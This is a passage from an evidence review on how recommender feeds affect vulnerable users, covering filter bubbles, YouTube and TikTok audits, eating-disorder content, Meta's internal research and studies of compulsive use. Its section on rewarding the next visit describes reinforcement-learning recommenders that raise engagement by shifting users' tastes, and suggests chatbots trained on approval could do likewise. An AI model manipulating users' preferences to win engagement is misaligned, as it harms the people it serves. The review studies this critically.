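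Some papers claim more than their simulations show. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, write that standard algorithms "often trap" suicidal users in echo chambers of harmful content. They tested this with film ratings and a simulated user whose crisis grew steadily worse. A language model had labelled 18% of the films harmful, but harmful films made up only about 9% of the standard recommender's top ten. That share stayed the same as the crisis worsened. Their proposed alternative removed harmful films as the crisis deepened, but the standard recommender had not trapped the simulated user in an echo chamber in the first place.

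### Rewarding the next visit

The recommenders in most of these models optimise for the user's reaction to the next item or list. A company can instead train a system to maximise engagement over many visits, using reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Such a system can increase engagement by changing what the user wants.

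Suppose the sixteen-year-old will see another hundred videos. If they are all sad and she consistently watches 60% of each, the total is equivalent to 60 full views. She watches only 40% of a typical true-crime clip, so a system that looks one video ahead would never choose one. But suppose that after twenty of them she becomes hooked and starts watching 90% of each. The first twenty true-crime clips bring in 8 views and the other eighty bring in 72, for a total of 80. A system that looks a hundred videos ahead would therefore get more views by showing her true crime. Its objective neither penalises nor measures the change in her taste.

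Carroll, Dragan and colleagues demonstrated this incentive in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They made some tastes easier to satisfy than others and compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning. They scored the items that simulated users chose both by the users' tastes at the time and by their original tastes.

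| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-sighted system achieved the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easy to satisfy. The items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues do not treat every change as bad, because people's tastes also develop on their own, so they also compared the results with those of a recommender that shows items at random. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate users would appear, and that nobody had yet measured how much this manipulation happens in practice.

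Companies use objectives of this kind on real users. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Kuaishou has fully launched. Its main aim is to shorten the time between a user's visits, and it is also rewarded for watch time and interactions. Each time a user's app requests videos, the system uses the user's history and profile, including age, to choose eight weights for predicted actions such as watching, liking and commenting. These weights are used to score the videos, and the app shows the six with the highest scores. Engineers choose the system's goal but don't set the weights for each user. Later gaps between visits count for less, but a gap twenty sessions later still counts about 36% as much as the next one.

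In a live test against an earlier method of tuning the weights, the system increased how often people opened the app by 0.45% and the number of daily users by 0.2%. The gains took about 100 days to reach these levels. Cai and colleagues describe retention as a reflection of "user satisfaction", though the system receives the same reward when people return out of habit.

De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in recommenders as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Kuaishou is a large exception. Pinterest, where people save images for later, pursues return visits differently. It trained a model to predict which images users would come back to. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

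These live tests show that companies reward systems for bringing people back, but none measured whether users' tastes changed. The evidence that such a reward can lead a system to change users' tastes comes from simulation. The same incentive could arise in a chatbot trained on its users' approval. Aiming for retention does not always narrow a feed, since Kuaishou's random insertions improved both retention and diversity.

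### Rabbit holes, filter bubbles and ordinary personalisation

The term "rabbit hole" implies movement towards something more extreme, though people often use it for any repetitive feed. The sixteen-year-old is in a rabbit hole if her feed goes from dead pets to break-ups and then to videos about self-harm, but not if she sees five hundred clips about dead pets, none more distressing than the first.

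Her feed would still be a filter bubble, meaning the system has narrowed the range of what it shows. This can happen while her taste stays the same, as in the first version of the example. Jiang and colleagues distinguish a filter bubble from an echo chamber, in which repeated exposure strengthens the user's interest.

In ordinary personalisation, people see different things because they like different things. A guitar student gets guitar lessons along with whatever else she enjoys, and the lessons appear less often when she loses interest. Even a very unusual feed can be ordinary personalisation in this sense.

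A narrower feed, a rabbit hole and a change in taste each require different evidence. To measure how narrow a feed became, researchers need only a record of what the app showed. To identify a rabbit hole, they must also rate the videos for intensity and check whether the ratings rise over time. To show that the feed changed someone's taste, they need to know what that person would have wanted without it.

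### How much users choose for themselves

Some of the best evidence against the rabbit-hole theory comes from studies of what real people watch on YouTube. On average, people did not watch more radical content over time, and their viewing closely matched what they looked at elsewhere on the web. In earlier audits, however, test accounts that blindly followed recommendations ended up with politically biased videos.

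*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) offers a simulation-based explanation for the disagreement. A recommender that suggests what similar users have watched can lead an account towards niche material if the account accepts every suggestion. But most people skip niche videos that don't appeal to them, and the system then recommends fewer.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of recommendations from those of users' choices. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Some histories were centrist and others included far-right content. For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then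 watched the 60 videos the real person had watched next. The other three followed simple rules, such as always choosing the top "up next" video or picking one at random from the homepage.

On average, the rule-following accounts ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had watched, the opposite of what would be expected if YouTube's recommendations pushed people towards extremes. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content, and it did not grow as the sequence went on. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also found that, after a burst of several far-right videos, real users went on to watch more partisan content than the accounts that followed recommendations. The bursts therefore seem to reflect a change in what people wanted rather than an overreaction by YouTube.

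In another experiment, accounts with a history of watching far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations largely disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but the homepage still showed a few after 90. The homepage took even longer to adjust for accounts with a longer far-right history.

Critics of such findings often object that the behaviour of average users is weak evidence about the most engaged ones. This is a fair objection to the studies of average viewing, and the simulation gives it some support, because skipping limits the supply of niche videos only for people who dislike them. It applies less to Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who deliberately oversampled heavy users. Far-right histories made up about 1% of their records, and they used all 58 histories with medium or high far-right viewing.

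The study also covers only political videos on desktop computers, so it provides little evidence about videos on grief or dieting watched on a teenager's phone. The accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and a slower experiment might have given different results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues apply their findings only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender. YouTube says it cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70% that year.

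The design can't test for preference shift either. It treats the difference between the person's viewing and a rule-following account's viewing as the person's own preference, even if years of recommendations helped to form that preference. The automated accounts can't reveal such an effect because they have no tastes to change.

The findings may also apply less well to short-video apps, which give users fewer chances to choose. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates users who take items from the recommended list at a set rate, called the adoption rate, and otherwise pick for themselves. This rate may be fairly low on YouTube's desktop site, where viewers can search, open a channel they subscribe to or follow a link from another site. In a full-screen feed it is close to 100%, because the app picks every clip and the viewer decides only how soon to swipe.

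## Who is vulnerable and what the feed shows them

The same feedback loop can be harmless to a viewer who swipes upsetting videos away and dangerous to one who can't stop watching them, so vulnerability is best understood as depending on both the person and the design. A person is vulnerable to a design if her age, health, circumstances or state of mind make it more likely to harm her than most people. A teenager recovering from anorexia may cope well with her friends' posts in date order, but badly with a feed that selects posts based on how long she pauses on diet videos.

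Vulnerability can last for years, as with youth, chronic illness and cognitive decline, or it can be temporary, as with grief, a run of sleepless nights or a lonely month in a new city. A platform can ask for a date of birth when people register, but registration doesn't record whether someone was recently bereaved. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues, whose simulation of a user in crisis was discussed earlier, represent vulnerability as a number between 0 (stable) and 1 (extreme crisis) that changes over time. They assume that other software has already done the harder task of working out this number.

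Consumer law has usually treated vulnerability as a property of certain groups. The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices gives special protection to people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and expects everyone else to be reasonably well informed and observant. Natali Helberger, Marijn Sax and colleagues rejected this division in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022). They argue that "digital vulnerability" is universal, because a company that continuously watches its users, experiments on them and alters what each of them sees can find or create the conditions in which any of them is easy to influence. Being well informed is little protection, since a user sees only her own version of the product and doesn't know what the company has learned about her.

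Some people are more vulnerable than others, which answers the objection that calling everyone vulnerable leaves regulators unable to tell whom to protect first. All car passengers wear seat belts because anyone can be hurt in a crash, and small children need special seats as well. A more serious limitation is that the argument concerns what companies could do, and evidence is needed to establish how often feeds actually reach people at their weakest.

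### Adolescents and older adults

There is a developmental reason to treat adolescents as vulnerable. Sensitivity to reward rises around puberty, while the brain systems that support planning and self-restraint keep maturing into the twenties. Adolescents also care a great deal about what their peers think of them, and a like count displays peer approval publicly as a number.

In May 2020, Meta staff described teenagers as "very vulnerable" because their decisions are "mainly driven by emotion, the intrigue of novelty and reward". The description comes from "Teen Fundamentals", an internal presentation that drew on neuroscience and nearly 80 of the company's own product studies. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued in the state's lawsuit against Meta, quotes the presentation. In it, staff wrote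 that the teenage brain is "usually about 80% mature" and that the remaining 20% is in the frontal cortex, which they linked to judgment, planning and foresight. They also noted that "approval and acceptance are huge rewards for teens" and that notifications, comments and likes keep them coming back.

The presentation is good evidence of what Meta's staff believed, but weaker evidence of how brains mature. No accepted scale exists for calling a brain 80% mature, and maturity depends on the task. Grace Icenogle, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. Performance on tests of memory and reasoning reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint and related traits kept developing past 18. A fifteen-year-old may therefore choose her privacy settings almost as sensibly as an adult would, but find it much harder to put the phone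 down at midnight.

Older people are vulnerable in some of the same ways as adolescents, but not all. They are on average slower to process information and worse at ignoring distractions, and dementia impairs memory and judgment. Retirement, bereavement and poor mobility can also leave them with fewer alternatives to the screen. However, when Daisy Burr and colleagues (2021) asked adults of different ages about their desires in daily life, they found that the older ones were better at resisting them. A healthy 75-year-old may therefore be at less risk from impulsiveness than a 25-year-old.

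Cognitive decline also varies from person to person, whereas everyone goes through adolescence. Jennifer Manly and colleagues (2022) estimated that 10% of Americans aged 65 and over had dementia and another 22% had mild cognitive impairment, which leaves about two-thirds with neither.

Any particular design leaves most members of either group unharmed. Suppose a feature harms 2% of adults and 6% of teenagers. Teenagers are three times as likely to be harmed, which is a good reason to treat them differently, but the feature does not harm 94% of them. Teenagers can therefore be vulnerable as a group even if every teenage user someone has met is happy. Evidence that the group is vulnerable also does not show that a particular teenager was harmed.

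### How a ranker finds a susceptible user

A recommender can detect a user's susceptibilities without data on her age or diagnosis. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 users find it hard to swipe away from diet videos. These users finish 70% of the diet videos they see, while everyone else finishes 30%. All users finish half of the comedy clips they see.

For a new user, the best estimate of the chance that she finishes a diet video is the average across users, 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.32, so comedy ranks first. But the app still shows her a diet video now and then. By Bayes' rule, each one she finishes multiplies the odds that she is susceptible by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each one she skips divides them by the same amount.

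| Diet videos finished in a row | Chance that she is susceptible | Chance that she finishes the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 32% |
| 2 | 22% | 39% |
| 4 | 61% | 54% |
| 6 | 89% | 66% |

After the fourth diet video, the forecast passes 50% and diet videos rank above comedy. Ranking requires only the last column. Software trained to predict viewing will learn to make such forecasts from other users' records, without calculating the middle column and without any engineer defining "susceptible".

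The ranker will also make mistakes. Of the 1,000 users, about 12 susceptible ones and about 8 others would finish their first four diet videos. One of those 8 might be a dietitian checking what her patients watch. Her feed would fill with diet videos too, although they may do her no harm. The method also picks up temporary states. For example, a man who has always skipped sad videos may start finishing them in the month after a funeral.

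Real systems can also use the other implicit signals described earlier. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) lists sound settings and profile visits among these signals on TikTok.

The same matching can put vulnerable people into other users' feeds. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in the New Mexico case that the product is "very good at connecting people with interests", including adults whose interest is little girls. An internal Meta document from June 2019 reported that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children in order to abuse them. The software could make these recommendations without any concept of grooming, because people who follow some children's accounts tend to follow others.

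The New Mexico judgment also quotes a Meta research presentation from June 2023, which states that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms" and that teenagers have "worse integrity experiences than adults". "Integrity" is Meta's word for work on harmful content and behaviour. The engagement terms are presumably the parts of the ranking score that reward predicted engagement. If so, Meta may have deliberately given those terms more weight for teenagers, or it may have used the same weights for everyone but predicted higher probabilities of watching and liking for teenagers, so that these terms dominated their scores. The judgment does not quote enough of the presentation to show which is correct. In either case, Meta's researchers had recognised that engagement had more influence on what teenagers saw.

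### Molly Russell

This pattern became widely known through the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London who died in November 2017. At the inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, heard that she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months. About 2,100 of them (13%) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest had emailed her recommendations for more images about depression. A Pinterest executive admitted that the site had not been safe when she used it, while a Meta executive defended many of the Instagram posts, saying that people were expressing their feelings.

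Walker concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, and that this content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He found that the platforms' algorithms had led to "binge periods" of such material and had selected some of it without her asking for it.

The inquest had a detailed record of what one child saw and did, which most research lacks. But the 2,100 posts were ones she had engaged with, so the figure does not indicate how much the feed showed her or what she would have found on her own. An inquest also establishes how one person died and does not estimate how many others see the same things.

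Instagram's researchers had already seen a similar risk. According to a press report in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), they warned in internal research from March 2020 that the Explore page, where an algorithm chooses the posts, could send users deep into harmful content.

The Molly Rose Foundation, the charity that Molly's family and friends founded, has since tried to measure how common such exposure is. Its guide for parents, *Making Sense of Algorithmic Harm*, reports that 47% of girls and a third of all teenagers aged 13 to 17 had seen high-risk suicide and self-harm content within a week. Children who were already struggling were much more likely to have seen it. The guide gives no sample size and does not define "high-risk", so the percentages are only a rough indication. It also warns that feeds often grow more intense over time, but a survey about a single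 week can't test this.

### Audits with test accounts

Researchers can check what an app recommends by setting up audit accounts, which are test accounts with a chosen age and a fixed pattern of behaviour. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* describes an early example, in which Instagram recommended accounts full of images of underweight women to users who had shown an interest in getting thin. Some of these accounts listed goal weights as low as 77 pounds.

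*Driven into Darkness*, a 2023 audit of TikTok by Amnesty International and its partners, used both automated and manually run accounts registered as 13-year-olds. After five to six hours, almost half of the videos shown to automated accounts that lingered on mental health content were about mental health and potentially harmful. This was about ten times the share shown to accounts with no such interest.

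In *Safer Scrolling* (2024), Kaitlyn Regehr and colleagues studied misogyny on TikTok. They interviewed young people who had engaged with extreme content online, and used the interviews to create profiles of several types of teenage boy, with interests and troubles such as loneliness. They then ran a TikTok account for each profile and watched more than 1,000 recommended videos over seven days. The share they classed as misogynistic rose from 13% to 56% in five days. TikTok said the method did not reflect how real people use the app.

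That reply is partly persuasive. A bored person puts the phone down or searches for something else, while an audit account keeps following its instructions. In the YouTube experiments described earlier, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that accounts following simple rules ended up with different videos from those that real people watched. A new account also has no history, so a few pauses affect its feed much more than they would affect one that a child has used for two years. The results depend, too, on which videos researchers classify as harmful or misogynistic.

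But the objection applies mainly to estimates of how often children see such material. If an account registered to a 13-year-old lingers on sad videos and then receives videos about suicide, this shows that the platform can recommend them in response to that behaviour, and a real child who behaves the same way may get a similar result. Amnesty's comparison with uninterested accounts indicates that the lingering led to the recommendations.

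The latest repeat is Plan International UK's *Tackling online harm*, from September 2026. Researchers created TikTok accounts modelled on 13- to 16-year-olds who liked football, gaming, dance or music, and scrolled for up to 20 minutes a day over five days. Unlike Amnesty's researchers, they engaged only with harmless videos that matched these interests. Gaydio's *Children's online feeds telling them how they should look and behave* puts the number of accounts at six.

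According to the charity, TikTok was showing girls' and boys' accounts clearly different content within 20 minutes. Girls' feeds stressed beauty and compliance, while boys' feeds stressed status and hostility to feminism. Within two hours, the accounts had also received videos about self-harm and suicide. The researchers reported these videos to TikTok, which judged that none of them broke its rules.

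This design answers one objection to the earlier audits, that the accounts received harmful videos because they had lingered on them. Because these accounts did not do so, the results are also poor evidence that the feed detects vulnerability. If an account that shows interest only in football receives videos about self-harm, the more likely explanation is that such videos reach many young users, or that people who like football clips often watch them too. Six accounts are also too few to estimate how often this happens. The charity's survey of 1,440 children aged 7 to 17 is broader but concerns milder content. In it, 70% of girls and 67% of boys said they regularly saw messages about how to look or behave.

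### What real feeds contain

Studies of real users' feeds avoid the problem of artificial behaviour. Meta conducted the largest such comparison of vulnerable and other teenagers internally, and Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) made it public. The "eating disorder adjacent" posts prominently displayed body parts, contained explicit judgments about body types or concerned disordered eating, but did not break Instagram's rules.

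According to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. The company's researchers then sampled by hand what those teenagers had seen over three months.

| Share of what they saw | 223 teens who often felt bad about their bodies | Other teens |
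|---|---|---|
| Eating-disorder-adjacent content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All content on mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

For a teenager who sees 200 posts a day, the first row works out to 21 such posts versus about 7. Meta's existing screening tools, which were built to catch rule violations, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content the researchers identified by hand. Andy Stone, the Meta spokesman who had defended the 2018 ranking change, said the research showed the company's commitment to improving its products. He added that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025.

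The researchers warned that they could not establish "the causal direction of these findings". The posts may have made some teenagers unhappy with their bodies, unhappy teenagers may have sought the posts out, or a third factor, such as an interest in fashion, may have led to both. The difference in exposure exists whichever explanation is correct. If unhappiness came first, the feed was showing the most body-focused content to the teenagers who already felt worst, as one would expect from a ranker that responds to their behaviour.

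A similar pattern appears on TikTok among people with a diagnosis. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, most of them with anorexia, and 49 healthy people, covering 1.03 million videos from one month. Those with eating disorders received 146% more videos about appearance, 142% more about exercise and 335% more about dieting than healthy users. They also received 4,343% more "toxic" videos, which promote eating disorders, or about 44 times as many. The ratio is probably this large because healthy users saw hardly any of these videos.

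Patients were much more likely than healthy users to receive dieting videos, but only slightly more likely to "like" them. In their 2026 review, Griffiths and colleagues take this to suggest that the feed responds to passive signals such as watch time. This is plausible, but patients may still have influenced what they were shown by watching every diet video to the end. The two groups spent about the same time on TikTok, so comparing their hours of use would not have revealed the difference in what they were shown.

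People trying to recover from an eating disorder can still be shown this material. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) judged that half of 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags contained elements that encourage eating disorders, such as weight comparisons. They also examined the feeds of 42 patients, a group of the same size and make-up as in the 2024 study. Patients who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders, with a correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after adjusting for the total number of videos they received. A system that recommends items based on past engagement may treat the two kinds of video as nearly identical because the same people watch both. Recovery videos could then act as the kind of "bridge" that appeared in Kalimeris and colleagues' simulations. The correlation fits this explanation, but would also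 arise if some patients looked for both kinds of video.

There is good evidence that illness can lead people to such content. The charity Beat points out that seeking harmful material can be a symptom of an eating disorder. In *The Association of Social Media Use and Eating Behaviour*, seven Belgian girls with anorexia described an urge to look for it, and the algorithms then showed them more. Griffiths and colleagues' review also cites a nine-week study of 252 female undergraduates, in which those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restricting food.

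Yet some of the girls in the Belgian study had come across such content before their diagnosis and thought it had contributed to their illness. In *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing*, 51.7% of users said they had come across content about bodies, diet or fitness without searching for it. The illness and the feed can also influence each other in the same person. A feed may show a girl a first video she did not look for, her illness may make it hard to skip, and the feed may then respond to her watching. A comparison at one point in time can't separate these steps. Researchers would need to follow users from before they became ill, or randomly change some users' feeds. Whether the exposure then damages health is a separate question.

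Interviews help to explain why people find it hard to leave. In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, young people with eating disorders described watching a single video and then repeatedly getting others like it, a pattern the researchers called "View One, See More". The University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* summarises a 2026 study in which 27 people aged 14 to 19 showed interviewers their real TikTok and Instagram feeds. Many understood how the recommendations worked but felt unable to change them. They said the "not interested" option had little effect, upsetting content came back after a while, and disagreeing with a comment brought more of the same. They often found the repetition more troubling than any single post, and videos that comforted them at first could become a burden.

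With 27 participants, the study can't show how common these experiences are, and teenagers may be wrong about why a video appeared. But it is evidence against the idea that vulnerability is mainly ignorance, because these teenagers knew roughly what the software was doing and knowing this did not help them much. We would expect this result from Helberger and colleagues' argument.

Feeds can also help vulnerable people. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports on interviews with 31 British adults with eating disorders. Many used social media to find practical advice on recovery and a kinder view of their bodies, though supportive spaces sometimes set off harmful comparisons. A filter that removed every video about eating disorders would also remove this support.

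Outsiders know about Meta's study only because someone leaked it, and companies have reasons not to collect such evidence or share it. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that, according to unredacted court documents, Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health. *Instagram aurait caché à son patron des données sur la sécurité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that a Meta lawyer ordered staff in 2023 to remove some data on teenagers' safety from an internal presentation. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied in court that he had asked anyone to limit what he saw. He said it was "news to me" that employees had limited his exposure to such data (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me' that Instagram employees limited his*).

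### Older users

These findings may not apply to older people. Meta and the Bristol researchers studied teenagers, the audits simulated teenage users, and the oldest patient in *Blurring the Boundaries* was 38. There is better evidence on what older people share. Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker (2019) found that, around the 2016 election, American Facebook users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites as the youngest adults did. But this does not establish whether Facebook's ranking had shown them more of these articles.

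A study like Griffiths and colleagues' would compare the feeds of older people with and without cognitive impairment, or before and after a bereavement. It could check whether impaired or grieving users are shown more miracle cures, political outrage or scam advertising, and whether they had looked for that content. Viewing histories are hard to collect because someone with dementia may be unable to give informed consent to share hers, and a tablet in a care home may hold the histories of several residents.

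Audit accounts would be easier to set up, but researchers would have to know how to make one behave like a person with memory loss. Such a person might watch the same video three times in an evening because they have forgotten the earlier viewings. A ranker that treats repeat viewing as a sign of interest would then show them more videos like it.

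## Heavy use, compulsive use and addiction

A woman who watches a video three times because she can't stop herself is using the app compulsively, but she leaves much the same viewing record as a woman who replays it because she keeps forgetting it.

Heavy use means spending many hours on a platform compared with other people. Habitual use starts automatically in response to a cue, such as sitting down on a bus. Compulsive use continues despite the user's considered wish to stop or cut down, and problematic use interferes with sleep, school, work or relationships. An addiction in the clinical sense involves both loss of control and serious harm, usually over many months. The number of hours is a poor guide to whether someone's use is habitual, compulsive, problematic or an addiction.

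| User | Hours a day | What happens | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired man | 6 | Watches concerts, is glad of it and still sees his friends | Heavy |
| Commuter | 1 | Opens Instagram on the bus without thinking and closes it at work | Habitual |
| Nurse | 1.5 | Deletes TikTok every Sunday and reinstalls it by Tuesday | Compulsive |
| Schoolboy | 3 | Scrolls until 2 a.m., falls asleep in lessons and sees nothing wrong with it | Problematic |
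| Student | 3 | Has failed her exams, lies about her use and has tried for a year to stop | Possibly an addiction |

*Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use* (Grund and Luciana, 2025) analysed hours of screen use and problematic use as separate outcomes in 4,754 American adolescents.

The definition of compulsive use does not fit some people well. An eight-year-old may have no considered view about how long to spend on an app, and someone with dementia may have forgotten the view they held.

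### What clinicians require

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognises one behavioural addiction, gambling disorder. A diagnosis requires at least four of nine symptoms within a year, along with significant distress or impairment. The symptoms include needing to bet more for the same excitement, restlessness when cutting down, and repeated failed attempts to stop. The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, also includes gaming disorder. That diagnosis requires that a person has impaired control over gaming, gives it priority over other activities, and continues despite harm.

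Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists social media addiction. Esther Rincón, a Spanish psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), says that clinicians therefore cannot diagnose it and have to rely on questionnaires, although they see very serious cases. She looks for tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal and negative consequences. She says scrolling in bed every night is a habit, but if a night without it leaves someone irritable and restless, it may have become a need. Its absence from the manuals doesn't settle whether the condition exists, since gaming disorder was missing from the WHO's manual until the latest edition.

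### How features might keep people using

Autoplay and infinite scroll remove pauses, such as the one between episodes, when people can decide whether to continue, so content keeps coming unless they act to stop it. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American YouTube users and found that autoplay and recommendations mainly weakened people's sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. When Schaffner and colleagues disabled autoplay on Netflix to test its effect, average viewing time and session length fell, according to Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra (2025) in *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction*.

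Short clips may make it even harder to stop. Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, studied a drama of 80 one-minute episodes on an American app, where viewers buy packages of tokens to unlock episodes. Judging by the packages they chose, paying viewers intended to watch for 28 minutes on average, but they watched for 51. Many kept buying small packages when one large package would have been cheaper. Viewers who were unsure about the series might also start with a small package, but they would buy a larger one once they decided they liked it. After buying the smallest package, 69% of viewers bought more, and this share stayed about the same however many episodes they had already seen.

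Bao estimates that the temptation to keep watching lasts 4.7 minutes on average. Someone deciding whether to start a twelve-minute video can expect the temptation to fade before the video ends, but a one-minute clip ends while it is still strong, and the next clip renews it.

Feeds also offer variable rewards: good items arrive unpredictably, as wins do on a slot machine. If one clip in eight delights a user and the order is random, the next clip still has a one-in-eight chance of doing so after twenty dull ones, so there is never an obvious time to give up. Animals rewarded on such schedules keep responding for a long time after the rewards stop. This is harder to test on a feed, because a company can't remove the surprises without changing the content. In the closest experiment, TikTok users were moved to a less personalised feed. Harpenau and colleagues report that the users opened the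 app less often, spent less time on it and regulated their use better, but also enjoyed it less. Pleasure was therefore part of the reason they had kept using it.

Notifications bring people back to an app after they have stopped using it. Meta's "Teen Fundamentals" presentation, which the New Mexico First Judicial District Court quoted, included a diagram with arrows from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". But turning off all notifications can have drawbacks for the user. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) delivered some people's phone notifications in three batches a day and gave others none. The first group felt less stressed and more in control, while those who received none reported more anxiety and fear of missing out.

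Likes reward people for posting. Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021) analysed over a million posts and found that people posted again sooner when likes had been coming in faster. An experiment with 176 participants confirmed that likes affected how soon people posted again. This is good evidence about posting, but it doesn't directly address watching, which is what most people on a video app mainly do.

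Damon McCoy, an expert witness in the New Mexico case, testified that people inside Meta considered autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "dark patterns and addictive-like designs". But in Harpenau and colleagues' survey of 3,252 Germans, most noticed no effect of such features on how long they used a service, though those who reported stronger effects also scored higher on addiction scales. Neither the testimony nor the survey measures what the features do. Staff can be wrong about their product, and users can easily miss the effect of a feature that works by removing a decision.

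If the lack of a stopping point is part of the problem, restoring one should help. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim, Kim and Song (2026) interrupted 84 people's short-video viewing by showing them their own live camera image, a selfie, their name or a black screen. The interruptions helped people stop of their own accord. Participants were most willing to keep using the black screen, which the researchers had included only as a control.

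### The Digital Addiction experiment

None of these studies estimates how much of people's ordinary use exceeds what they would choose for themselves. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) set out to do so with about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. The researchers recruited participants through advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

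The first was a bonus of about $2.50 for each hour participants cut from their use over three weeks. It reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who had not been offered the bonus, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes a day less. This persistence is evidence of habit formation, where using something now increases the desire to use it later.

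The second treatment let people set daily time limits on each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most participants could not override them immediately. Without being paid to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the last weeks of the study. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People who could stop when they meant to would have no reason to pay for such limits, but participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

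Allcott and colleagues call the combination of habit formation and self-control problems "digital addiction", following a definition from economics that does not require clinical harm. In their model, past use builds up a stock of habit, s, which makes further use more attractive:

s_(t+1) = ρ(s_t + x_t)

Here x_t is use in period t, and ρ (0 ≤ ρ < 1) determines how much of the habit carries over. A person planning ahead values using the apps at u, but when the moment comes she acts as if it were worth u + γx, where γ is the strength of temptation. If γ is above zero, she uses the apps for longer than she would have chosen in advance.

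The model treats the 22 minutes that the limits removed as the direct effect of temptation. Those minutes also strengthen the habit, which leads to more use, which strengthens it again. In a simplified version, if each extra minute of daily use eventually adds h minutes of further demand, the total is:

22 + 22h + 22h² + … = 22/(1 − h)

With h at about 0.54, this comes to the full model's estimate of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

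The 31% is a share of time, not the share of people who are addicted. In a later summary, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The experiment directly supports only 22 of the 48 minutes, and the rest comes from a model that makes assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. The 22-minute figure may be too low if the limits removed only some of the temptation, or too high for ordinary users, because the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. The participants were 34 on average, and none was under 18 or over 64.

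### Later experiments

Newer studies have repeated parts of this work with other designs. Olgun and colleagues (2026) successfully replicated a different experiment that rewarded people for using social media less, according to FORRT's *Reducing problematic social media use via a package intervention*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

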